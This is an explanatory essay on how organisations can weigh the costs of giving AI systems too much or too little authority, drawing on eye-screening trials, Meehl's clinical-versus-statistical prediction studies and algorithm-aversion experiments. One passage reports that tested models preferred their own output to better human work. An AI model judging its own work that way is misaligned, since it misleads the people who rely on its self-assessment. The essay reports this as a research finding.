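# The costs of too much and too little AI autonomy, and how to weigh them

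## What are the two costs, and how do they fit into one calculation?

An AI system's autonomy is the set of decisions or actions it may carry out without a person approving each one. Hospitals, banks, software companies and their regulators have to decide how much autonomy to allow. If they allow too much, the AI's mistakes go uncorrected, and if they allow too little, people keep making decisions that the AI would have made better. An organisation can estimate both losses in the same units, whether money, hours or lives, and compare them.

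One such decision is whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and treatment works best early. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system called IDx-DR to make this decision from photographs that ordinary clinic staff take, with no clinician reading them.

Suppose a clinic withholds that authority and refers everyone to a specialist. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared the two policies in a randomised trial with 164 patients aged 8 to 21. All 81 patients in the AI group got their eye exam. In the referral group, only 18 of 82 (22%) had an exam within six months, even though staff had explained why it mattered.

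Now suppose the clinic lets the AI decide. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR on 819 adults, 198 of whom had disease serious enough to need a specialist. The AI caught 173 of these cases, missed 25, and wrongly flagged 65 of the other 621 people. It checked for only one condition, so it gave no warning to six people with a possible sign of glaucoma, a different eye disease.

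Whether those 25 missed patients count against the AI depends on what would have happened to them otherwise. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, eye doctors caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases against the same standard, and fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of exams. If doctors catch 73% of cases and half of patients attend, referral finds about 37 cases in 100, compared with 87 for the AI among patients whose photographs it can read. People with ties to the developer co-wrote both trials, so a sceptic may want to discount the numbers somewhat, though the gap is wide. The answer could also differ in a hospital that already sends every patient's photographs to an expert reading centre, where handing the decision to the AI might add misses and save little.

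### The terms and the range of arrangements

Over-delegation means giving an AI authority over decisions where its expected loss is higher than that of the best available alternative. Under-delegation means withholding authority where the AI's expected loss would be lower than that of the people who decide instead. Expected loss is the probability of each bad outcome times the size of its harm, added up, including losses from review and delay. An AI that makes serious mistakes may therefore still have too little authority.

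Review cost is the money, time and delay spent when a person checks or makes a decision. Delay is the easiest part to forget. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review article, describes a trial in Rwanda in which an AI picked out 275 patients for referral. Of those who heard the AI's result at once, 51.5% went to the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who had to wait for a human grader.

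Review also uses up the savings that justified adopting the AI. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that real oversight of general-purpose AI takes the same time, attention and expertise that agencies adopted the AI to free up. Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

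Between a person doing everything and an AI doing everything lie several arrangements:

- A person decides alone.
- The AI advises and a person decides.
- The AI proposes and a person approves each action.
- The AI acts while a person watches and can step in.
- The AI acts alone.

Only the last two arrangements formally give the AI authority in the sense defined above, but a person who approves everything without reading it has handed over that authority in practice. An organisation can also mix arrangements, for instance by letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about and sending the rest to people.

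Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, set out a similar ladder of five levels for AI agents, which are programs that take actions such as browsing the web or running code. They name the levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a program that only does arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. In practice, most organisations have given agents little autonomy. In a study of 86 deployed systems cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

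### A worked example

A hypothetical company decides 10,000 refund claims a year. Its staff get 7% of them wrong, and an AI would get 4% wrong. That gap is plausible because simple formulas have often predicted outcomes better than experts. Each error costs $500, and each human decision costs $15 in staff time. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the AI costs nothing to run.

| | People decide | AI decides |
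|---|---|---|
| Errors a year | 700 | 400 |
| Cost of errors | $350,000 | $200,000 |
| Review cost | $150,000 | $0 |
| Expected loss | $500,000 | $200,000 |

Withholding authority from the AI costs the company $300,000 a year, half in staff time and half because the AI judges claims better than the staff do. People would become the cheaper choice only if the AI got more than 10% of claims wrong, compared with the staff's 7%.

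Leaving out one term can reverse the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for how much of an agent's work should go unreviewed. If *a* is the unreviewed share, *c* the cost of reviewing one action and *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed one, the cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. With β at zero the answer is all or nothing: review everything if *h* is greater than *c*, and nothing otherwise. With β above zero, and *h* below *c*, the cheapest share is (c − h)/(2βh), capped at 1. The book's own illustrations leave 78% of actions unreviewed when harm is about a third of the review cost, 8% when it is four-fifths, and none when harm exceeds the review cost.

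For the refund company, *h* is 4% of $500, or $20, and *c* is $15. By this formula, people should review every claim, even though the AI costs $300,000 less in the table. The formula includes the $15 cost of a review but leaves out the cost of the reviewer's mistakes, which is $35 a claim in the example. If reviewers caught every error, full review would be the right policy. So a company has to measure its reviewers' error rate as well as the AI's.

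The table also leaves something out. It treats errors as small and separate, and software can go wrong in every case at once, or in a way that has nothing to do with the ordinary cost of a mistake. Say the AI might have a systematic fault that costs $50 million, ten times the price of getting every claim in a year wrong. Perhaps it leaks customers' bank details or pays out without limit. If *p* is the yearly chance of this, the AI's expected loss becomes $200,000 plus $50 million times *p*. At *p* = 0.1% that is $250,000, still half the cost of using people. At 1% it is $700,000. The sign flips at $300,000 divided by $50 million, which is 0.6%. (People can fail systematically too, for example when a manager sends the whole department a wrong instruction. Strictly, *p* is the extra chance that the AI brings.)

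Faults on this scale do happen. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software with a configuration error that reactivated old code, and the firm lost $440 million in the 45 minutes it took staff to stop the software. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use the case to illustrate how to split expected loss into three factors: the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure causes harm, and the average cost of that harm. A company can work on each factor separately. If the refund company could install a cut-off that held the damage to $5 million, the AI would remain the cheaper choice up to a yearly fault chance of 6%, or lower once the cost of the cut-off is included.

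The first factor is hard to estimate. Srivastava and Sah put it at 98% for Knight Capital by dividing the actual loss by an assumed maximum exposure and an assumed level of automation. But the fact that a disaster happened is very little evidence of how likely it was. They leave measuring the factor to future work, which they estimate would require more than 500 recorded incidents and a count of the deployments those incidents came from.

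Testing does not easily fill the gap. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends backing any claim that work needs no review with about 3/*q* clean audits, where *q* is the highest acceptable error rate. If the true rate were *q*, the chance of *n* clean audits in a row would be (1 − *q*) to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*. To support a claim that the yearly chance of a fault is at most 0.6%, the company would need about 500 years without one.

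It could instead watch 500 copies of the AI for one year, but that works only if the copies fail independently. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that systems which share models and training data tend to fail on the same cases. The choice therefore depends less on the difference between 7% and 4% than on the chance of a rare event, which nobody has measured. Many real decisions about AI authority also depend on unmeasured chances of rare events, and a more precise estimate of the everyday error rate does little to help with them.

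### Misuse, disuse and what people notice

Engineers knew both kinds of failure long before modern AI. In 1997 Parasuraman, a psychologist, and Riley, a researcher at the manufacturer Honeywell, named them in *Humans and Automation*. "Misuse" means that operators trust a machine too much and stop watching it properly. "Disuse" means that they ignore or switch off a machine that would have helped them, commonly because it has raised too many false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley blamed many such alarms on designers who overlooked how rare the danger was. When few people have a condition, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. In the trial with young patients, the AI flagged 25 people, and a retina specialist's review of the images implies that about 15 of them did not have the disease.

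Later writers asked why operators choose badly. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats both failures as wrong choices between automatic and manual control, which people make partly because they misjudge what each is worth. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue that people misuse a machine when they trust it more than its capability warrants, and leave it idle when they trust it less. All this work is mainly about the operator at the controls. Over-delegation and under-delegation concern the organisation that decides what the machine may do, and are judged by expected loss instead of trust. Parasuraman and Riley used "abuse" for automating too carelessly at that level, but had no matching term for a manager who automates too little.

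Lee and See open their article with two examples of misuse: an Airbus A320 that crashed on autopilot while its pilots failed to intervene, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and so lost some of the benefit. A machine's error has an identifiable victim and date, but a forgone benefit shows up only as a statistic, once somebody works out what would have happened otherwise.

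The eye trial shows how hard such a loss can be to see. According to the specialist's review, about 10 of the 81 patients in the AI group had the disease. Patients were assigned to groups at random, so roughly ten of the 82 in the referral group presumably had it too. None of the 18 who got an exam had it, so the patients who did were probably among the 64 who never went, and nobody knows which ones they were. Without the AI group for comparison, the clinic's files would have shown some missed appointments but no harm.

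A patient whom the AI wrongly clears is much easier to find than one who was never examined. The record shows an image, a date and a wrong result, and someone can be held responsible. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, but nobody accepts liability for an exam that never took place. Regulators face the same imbalance, since they can expect to be questioned for approving a faulty system but are seldom questioned for delaying a good one.

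Srivastava and Sah point out that public databases of AI incidents mostly record highly visible events. Their own model has a related gap, because it assumes that harm occurs only when the AI fails. In their illustration, a lender handles 1,000 credit applications a month, and human review cuts the expected loss from $1,275,000 to $225,000 for $100,000 in oversight costs. The calculation omits cases where a reviewer rejects an applicant whom the AI would rightly have accepted.

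Not every forgone benefit is large. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of US patients with diabetes had AI screening between 2019 and 2023, although a payment code has existed since 2021. Many of the others see an eye doctor anyway, so it would be wrong to count them all as a loss. Screening also saves sight only if treatment follows, and Chen and Chen (2026) note in *From validation to public health impact* that few studies track patients that far. Even in the trial, 9 of the 25 young people the AI flagged had not seen a specialist six months later.

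## When do formulas and AI systems decide better than experts?

In the refund example, handing claims to the AI was worthwhile partly because we assumed it made fewer mistakes than the staff. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions for about a century, mostly by comparing experts with formulas far simpler than any current AI system. The formulas have usually done better, for reasons that also help to show where an AI might do worse.

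### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, framed the debate in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which asked whether expert judgement or a fixed formula is right more often. Suppose a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will reoffend. Its members can read his file and form an opinion. Meehl called this clinical judgement, a term that covers any profession, not only medicine. Or a clerk can put the facts in the file through a formula, which psychologists now call mechanical prediction.

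He kept this apart from the question of which facts to collect. A formula can use a psychiatrist's impressions, just as a psychiatrist can weigh test scores by feel. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 study by Wittman of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia that shows the difference. Wittman scored patients on a 30-item scale, with some items as subjective as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in the Freudian sense. Psychiatric staff discussed the same patients at a conference and made their own predictions. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the staff about 45%. Since much of what went into the scale was clinical opinion, the staff apparently did poorly because of how they combined their observations.

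A fair comparison requires the formula and the expert to judge the same cases, because otherwise one might get easier ones. Both need the same information, although a win for the formula is stronger evidence if the expert had more. Researchers must also find out what actually happened, preferably without relying on either side. In Wittman's study, hospital staff made predictions and also judged how well the treatment had worked, which probably made their predictions look more accurate. The formula must be tested on new cases, because one with many adjustable weights can fit old cases by chance.

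In the earliest comparison Meehl found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age and type of offence, and counted how many were favourable. According to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), only one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable facts reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists did about as well as the count when they predicted success. When they predicted failure, one was right 30% of the time and another 51%, compared with 51% for the count. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every man.

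### What the comparisons found

By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, and in all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts. Meehl's book annoyed many clinicians, who ran more studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies containing 617 comparisons. The predictions ranged from medical diagnoses to parole violations and bankruptcies, and the judges ranged from people with no experience to medical specialists. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than the judges.

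A result counted as a win only if the difference was at least as large as the gap between a 50% and a 60% success rate. By that standard, the formula won in 64 studies, experts won in 8, and the two were roughly even in 64. In other versions of the analysis, the formula was clearly ahead in 33% to 47% of studies and experts were clearly ahead in 6% to 16%. Experts' experience and professional training made little difference, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

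Grove had hoped to find areas in which experts do better, but the eight studies in which they did had no obvious feature in common, such as subject or profession. Grove and Meehl attribute these results to chance and to the experts' extra information, since in most of the 136 studies the experts had facts that the formula lacked, and the reverse was never true. That explanation is plausible, though eight studies are too few to rule out a pattern.

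In the 64 draws, the formula is still the better choice if it is cheaper to run. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But formulas are not always cheaper. In the 1990s a commercial computer report on a standard personality test cost about $30, while a clinician on $30 an hour could interpret the same test in 10 to 40 minutes, for $5 to $20, and so was better value if the two were equally accurate.

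Grove and Meehl worked together, so a check by another team is useful. Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, collected 67 studies of mental health practitioners spanning 56 years. In the strictest set, with 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. Recht reports that 52% of the comparisons favoured statistics, 10% favoured the practitioners, and 38% were about even. The two teams disagree about how much the advantage varies, which matters for delegation. Grove's team found much the same advantage everywhere, while Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that its size depended on the type of prediction, the setting, the kind of formula and the amount of information.

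*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies of hiring and university admissions in which experts and formulas used the same kinds of information about applicants. The figures below are correlations between their predictions and later outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

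| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information than the formula used. For a company that hires 30% of its applicants, the researchers estimate that using expert judgement instead of a formula loses about a quarter of the extra good hires that the selection process produces. Even so, Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) note that practitioners seldom use formulas.

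Neither method predicts job performance well. The formula accounts for 19% of the variation in performance and the experts for 8%, based on squaring their correlations. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for formulas that fit old data by chance, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, although the experts did not do better on either.

Before that correction, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 students, in which the faculty's ratings had a correlation of 0.74 and the formula had 0.54. The faculty had seen a measure of past achievement that the formula left out. The result could be luck in so small a sample, but it would also be expected if experts sometimes have useful information that the formula lacks.

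### Why formulas win

A formula gives the same answer every time it gets the same facts, but an expert often doesn't, and this inconsistency makes the expert's predictions less accurate. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and 20 of them will reoffend. Nothing in the files separates the 20 from the others, so the best prediction for each man is a 20% chance of reoffending.

Now score each prediction by its squared error, a common measure in which lower is better. If the prediction is *p*, the average error is

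0.2(1 − p)² + 0.8p²

which is lowest at p = 0.2, where it equals 0.16. An expert might instead give half of the men 0% and the other half 40%, because of some impression that has nothing to do with reoffending. The average prediction is still 20%, but the error rises to 0.20. Recht proves a more general version. Once we agree to score predictions by their average, the best prediction for people with identical records depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them and on the scoring rule.

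Experts also give facts the wrong weight. A hiring manager may be struck by a confident handshake and pay too little attention to a test score. A statistician can instead choose weights by checking which facts went with good outcomes in the past. Psychologists separate bad weights from inconsistency with a method called the lens model, which uses three numbers:

- *R*, the correlation between the best simple formula's predictions and the outcome.
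- *G*, the agreement between that formula and the weights an expert uses on average.
- *S*, the consistency with which the expert sticks to those weights.

If the expert has no insight beyond the recorded facts, the correlation between the expert's predictions and the outcome is *R* × *G* × *S*. If *R* is 0.6, *G* is 0.8 and *S* is 0.7, the best formula scores 0.60 and the expert scores 0.34. A formula that copies the expert's average weights and applies them consistently would score *R* × *G*, or 0.48. It would beat the expert even though it was built without any data on outcomes.

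The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built formulas from clinicians' own judgements and reported in 1970 that the formulas tended to predict better than the clinicians did. Kuncel and colleagues describe the same result as a consistent finding of lens-model research. It suggests that an organisation with no record of outcomes could improve its decisions cheaply by working out how its experts usually weigh the facts and applying those weights to every case.

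Another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, argued in 1979 that the exact weights often matter little. Burgess had given every fact about a prisoner the same weight, and his count still worked. Suppose the best formula for predicting grades gives a test score twice the weight of school marks, with both on the same scale, and that test scores and marks have a correlation of 0.3. A formula that weights them equally will still have 97% of the best formula's correlation with grades. Each fact mainly needs to push the prediction in the right direction. Fitted weights do still help, since in Grove's 136 studies plain sums did less well against the experts than fitted formulas did.

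Experts may not correct their weights as they gain experience, because many get little clear feedback. Dawes, Faust and Meehl pointed this out in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 article in *Science*. A psychologist who advises a court may never hear what became of the defendant. An admissions officer sees how the accepted students do but learns nothing about the rejected ones, some of whom might have done better. People also remember striking cases better than typical ones. Grove and Meehl, who describe clinical experience as "a prestigious synonym for anecdotal evidence", found that years of practice add little.

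The formula can be simple, but it depends on people who know which facts to look for and someone to observe and record them. In Wittman's study, the psychiatrists did much of that work. A company that dismissed all its experts because of Meehl's findings might soon have no facts to put into the formula.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to formulas. In his example, a table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will cut the estimate to almost zero, but the table has no column for broken legs and still gives 90%. Experts sometimes know a decisive fact like this, and an organisation loses the benefit of that knowledge if it forbids overrides (human decisions that depart from the system's recommendation).

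But experts can also mistake ordinary cases for exceptions. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 800 right, and an expert overrides 100 of the decisions. In 20 of these cases, she has spotted a decisive fact and the formula was wrong. The other 80 are ordinary cases that only seemed unusual to her, so the formula would have been right in about 64 of them and wrong in 16. Her overrides are therefore right about 36 times, where the formula would have been right about 64 times, and the total number of correct decisions falls from 800 to about 772.

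She would need a real broken leg in about 38 of her 100 overrides to break even. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, reversing a yes-or-no decision helps only in cases where the formula is wrong more than half the time. Such cases may be hard to pick out when the formula is right 80% of the time overall.

The evidence suggests that experts seldom gain enough from extra facts to beat a formula. They had extra facts in most of Grove's 136 studies but beat the formula in only eight. The lens model measures this gain as the correlation between the part of the expert's judgement that the recorded facts do not explain and the part of the outcome that those facts do not explain. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 2008 review by Karelaia and Hogarth in which this correlation is typically zero or very small. In the example with *R* at 0.6, it would have to exceed about 0.25 for the expert to beat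 a formula that copied her, and about 0.46 to beat the best formula.

Showing experts the formula's answer does not seem to solve the problem. According to *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a researcher's online notebook, experts who can see the answer still do worse than the formula alone, apparently because they rely too much on their own view.

But these results describe averages over mostly routine cases. A decisive fact that turns up once in 1,000 cases will barely change a correlation, but it may still be worth catching if a mistake in that case would kill someone. An organisation could allow overrides only for reasons it has listed in advance, such as a drug allergy that the system has no field for. If the same reason keeps coming up, the organisation can add a field for it.

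Meehl argued that if a clinician says a case is different, or that she feels surer this time, somebody should count how often she is right when she says so. "Always the actuary will have the final word", he concluded. A company can follow this advice by recording each time a reviewer overrides the system, the reason and the eventual result. Without this record, it cannot tell whether a reviewer's overrides make decisions better or worse.

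### What the critics say

Recht accepts Meehl's evidence but calls the contest "a rigged game" because it covers questions with a short list of possible answers, uses machine-readable facts, and scores both sides on their average performance. A trial judge or family doctor may care about benefits that nobody scores. To the person affected, their own result also matters more than the average.

Recht's proof that statistics must outperform experts applies only when the expert has nothing beyond the recorded facts. We need the studies to explain why experts with additional facts also tend to do worse.

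The complaint about unscored benefits is harder to answer. In hiring, researchers usually measure job performance by supervisors' ratings, and a panel might reasonably want someone who will help colleagues in ways a supervisor never notices. But if an organisation cannot say what a good result is, it has no grounds for assuming that its experts achieve one. It could at least ask colleagues for ratings and see whether the panel predicts those better than a formula does.

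Accurate predictions also don't guarantee good decisions. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that psychologists have compared doctors' risk assessments with those of formulas, but have not shown that patients do better when doctors must follow fixed guidelines. Being usually right about who is ill is weak evidence that a doctor can estimate the risk of illness well. Suppose a treatment is worth giving when the risk of illness is above 10%. A doctor who says that a patient at 5% risk and another at 30% are both healthy will usually be right, but the second patient should get the treatment and the first should not.

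*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* highlights the legal scholar Sonja Starr's 2014 argument that a formula may correctly predict who will reoffend under current practice without predicting how a longer sentence would change that risk. Grove and Meehl argue that anyone who chooses an intervention relies on some prediction about its effects. That is true, but the choice requires a prediction about each option, and most of the formulas in these studies predicted only what would happen under existing practice.

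Formulas also go out of date. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years. Kuncel and colleagues are less worried about hiring formulas. They say the qualities that make a good manager have changed little since the 1950s, and that a formula keeps most of its predictive power when the ideal weights shift.

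Both can be right, because they refer to different kinds of accuracy. If every prisoner's risk of reoffending doubles, a formula may still rank prisoners correctly even though all its probabilities are half what they should be. It would no longer be calibrated, meaning its probabilities would not match how often the outcome occurs. A university that admits the top 200 applicants needs only a good ranking, but a hospital that treats everyone whose risk is above 10% also needs accurate probabilities.

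Some psychologists have found that people judge well with simple rules of thumb when they face familiar problems in their natural form. The notebook's author is unsure how to reconcile this with Meehl's results. Perhaps the experiments took experts out of their usual setting, which may explain some of the results. But Burgess used the opinions of working prison psychiatrists, and assessors in many of the hiring studies were judging real candidates.

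### Current AI systems

Meehl thought that open-ended questions needed an expert. A doctor with a new patient has to decide what to ask and which tests to order before there is any information to combine, and there are thousands of possible diagnoses. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, an AI system that does this kind of work, in *Science*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests.

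In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. These gaps are much larger than the 10% average in Grove's studies, and diagnosing these cases is a task Meehl would probably have left to doctors.

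The comparison seems to meet most of his conditions, since both sides could ask questions and order tests, and each case had a correct diagnosis to check against. But a simulated patient does not arrive confused, leave out the important symptom or get worse while waiting for a scan. Physicians normally see and examine their patients, so the format may have lowered their scores more than the AI's. The scores also count every wrong diagnosis equally, although mistaking a heart attack for indigestion is far worse than the reverse. A hospital could reasonably conclude that its doctors should consult such a system, but before letting it diagnose emergency patients alone, the hospital would want results from real patients and an account of what happened to the 20% it misdiagnosed.

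Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, by contrast tested six recent models on its own work. It reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of them met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, though two of Anthropic's Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for using a model to check its own work.

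Research of this kind has no answer key. Epoch graded the work by hand, and a different employer might have graded it more generously. An AI system that falls short of the standard for staff may still be worth using, since a slightly worse report may be good enough if it costs a hundredth as much. Epoch's test does clearly show that a general score is a poor guide to performance on a particular job. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks, yet GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on Epoch's own tasks, 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2.

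An organisation considering giving an AI authority therefore has to compare it with its own staff on its own cases. Grove and Meehl suggest that a clinic can check a formula by having a trainee or clerk tally hits and misses over a few hundred cases. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the gap between the AI and the staff. If each decided a separate sample, a gap as wide as 80% against 35% would probably show up within about 15 cases a side. The refund company would need about 900 claims a side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 4% error rate and a 7% one.

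It would also have to establish the right answer for each claim, perhaps by paying for a careful audit. For refunds, the only obstacle is the expense. But in a bail case, if the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court.

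## Why do people withhold authority from systems that decide better?

For decades after Meehl's book, psychologists passed on stories of experts who refused to use formulas, but they had little evidence about why. They now call it algorithm aversion when people prefer a human's decision to an algorithm's even though the algorithm performs better. Experiments since 2015 suggest that this preference is real but less general than the stories implied. It also has several causes, so a manager who wants people to use a better system needs to know which one applies.

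### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to play a business school admissions officer. Participants read facts about real past students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model also predicted these ranks from the same facts.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly split 361 people into four groups. One group watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the right answer after each. A second group made 15 predictions themselves and got the same feedback. A third group saw both sets of predictions, and the fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's next ten predictions or their own, earning $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

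The model predicted better than the participants, missing by 22 percentiles on average while they missed by 27. Betting on the model would have earned $1.78 and betting on oneself $1.38, so people who chose themselves gave up more than a fifth of their expected bonus. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five experiments, those who had watched it bet on the human most of the time.

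The pattern held when the alternative was another participant's predictions, and in a task where the model's lead was much larger. In that task, people guessed how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice the model's. Across all five experiments, the 741 people who saw both the model and a human perform were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of them (83%) saw it do better.

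Watching the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it in all four experiments that varied what people saw, while watching a human make larger mistakes clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one. Unrealistic expectations may have contributed. Before seeing any predictions, participants in the larger airline experiment expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place 17, but the actual figures were 6 and 2.

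The effect was not always large. Among participants in that experiment who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform, and 55% still did after seeing it fail.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Everyone could then revise their guess, and the researchers calculated

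weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, hears advice of 163, and revises to 153 has put 50% weight on the advice. On average, participants put 45% weight on advice attributed to an algorithm and 30% on the same advice attributed to people. They also favored the algorithm's advice when predicting songs' chart positions and even whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to guess the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected algorithm aversion.

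The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and in the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model perform also tended to favour it or had no preference. People's choices also depend on the alternative to the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own judgement.

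People can also prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still use it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm that had drawn on 314 people's guesses, and told others that it came from one person. A participant's own guess adds almost nothing to an average of 314, so the first group should have adopted the algorithm's figure almost entirely. They moved only 34% of the way towards it, while the second group moved 24% of the way towards the lone adviser's figure.

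Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals, who put little weight on advice from any source, including an algorithm. As a result, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary people who had received the algorithm's advice. The accuracy comparison rests on only three questions, but the result is discouraging because an organisation that wants to delegate decisions usually has to persuade its experts first.

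### How common is the aversion?

Two 2025 reviews combined many experiments on this subject. Both use Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. *Not all AI is created equal* covers 440 results from 76,142 people across two decades of consumer research. It reports an average d of −0.21, so about 58% of responses to the human alternative were more favourable than the average response to AI. The aversion was stronger in transport and public safety than in business, weaker in more realistic experiments, and close to zero in the most recent years.

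*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) draws on 163 studies with 82,078 people and explains the mixed results with two conditions. People favour AI (d = 0.27) when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. If either condition fails, they favour the human (d = −0.50). By this account, someone might welcome an algorithm that checks a tax return but reject one that offers marriage counselling, however good its advice.

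The reviews conflict on how people respond to robots. *Not all AI is created equal* reports that consumers responded worst to AI with a physical body, whereas *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports that when people preferred AI, their preference was stronger for robots than for software. A company planning to put a robot in its lobby would have to test how people respond to it.

Neither average measures how much an organisation loses by withholding authority. In the refund example, a claim costs $50 when staff decide it and $20 when the AI does, counting errors and staff time, so the company loses $30 on each claim it keeps from the AI. The total loss depends on how many claims managers withhold, not on how strongly they dislike the AI. Managers who only mildly dislike it but withhold 1,000 claims cost the company $30,000. If the AI got more than 10% of claims wrong, managers who refused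 to use it would save the company money.

### A taste for control

Some people keep decisions because they like making them. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) had 50 people choose repeatedly between two shapes. In one part of the experiment a correct choice won £10, and in the other a wrong choice lost £10. The outcomes were random, so nobody could do better than 50%. Participants could instead pay a computer program to choose, and they saw each program's success rate and fee before deciding.

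Delegating was the better choice half the time, but participants kept control in about 48% of the cases where they should have delegated. They delegated in only 5% of the cases where they should have kept control. In the part with winnings, the average participant handed over the choice only when the program's expected payout reached about £8.15, even though choosing for themselves was worth £5.

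Overconfidence explains some of that £3.15 gap, since participants thought they were right 57% of the time. After allowing for overconfidence, the researchers estimate that people gave up £2.50 to keep control when they stood to win and £3.53 when they stood to lose. Participants seem to have known this, because when asked how well they had delegated, they gave accurate answers on average.

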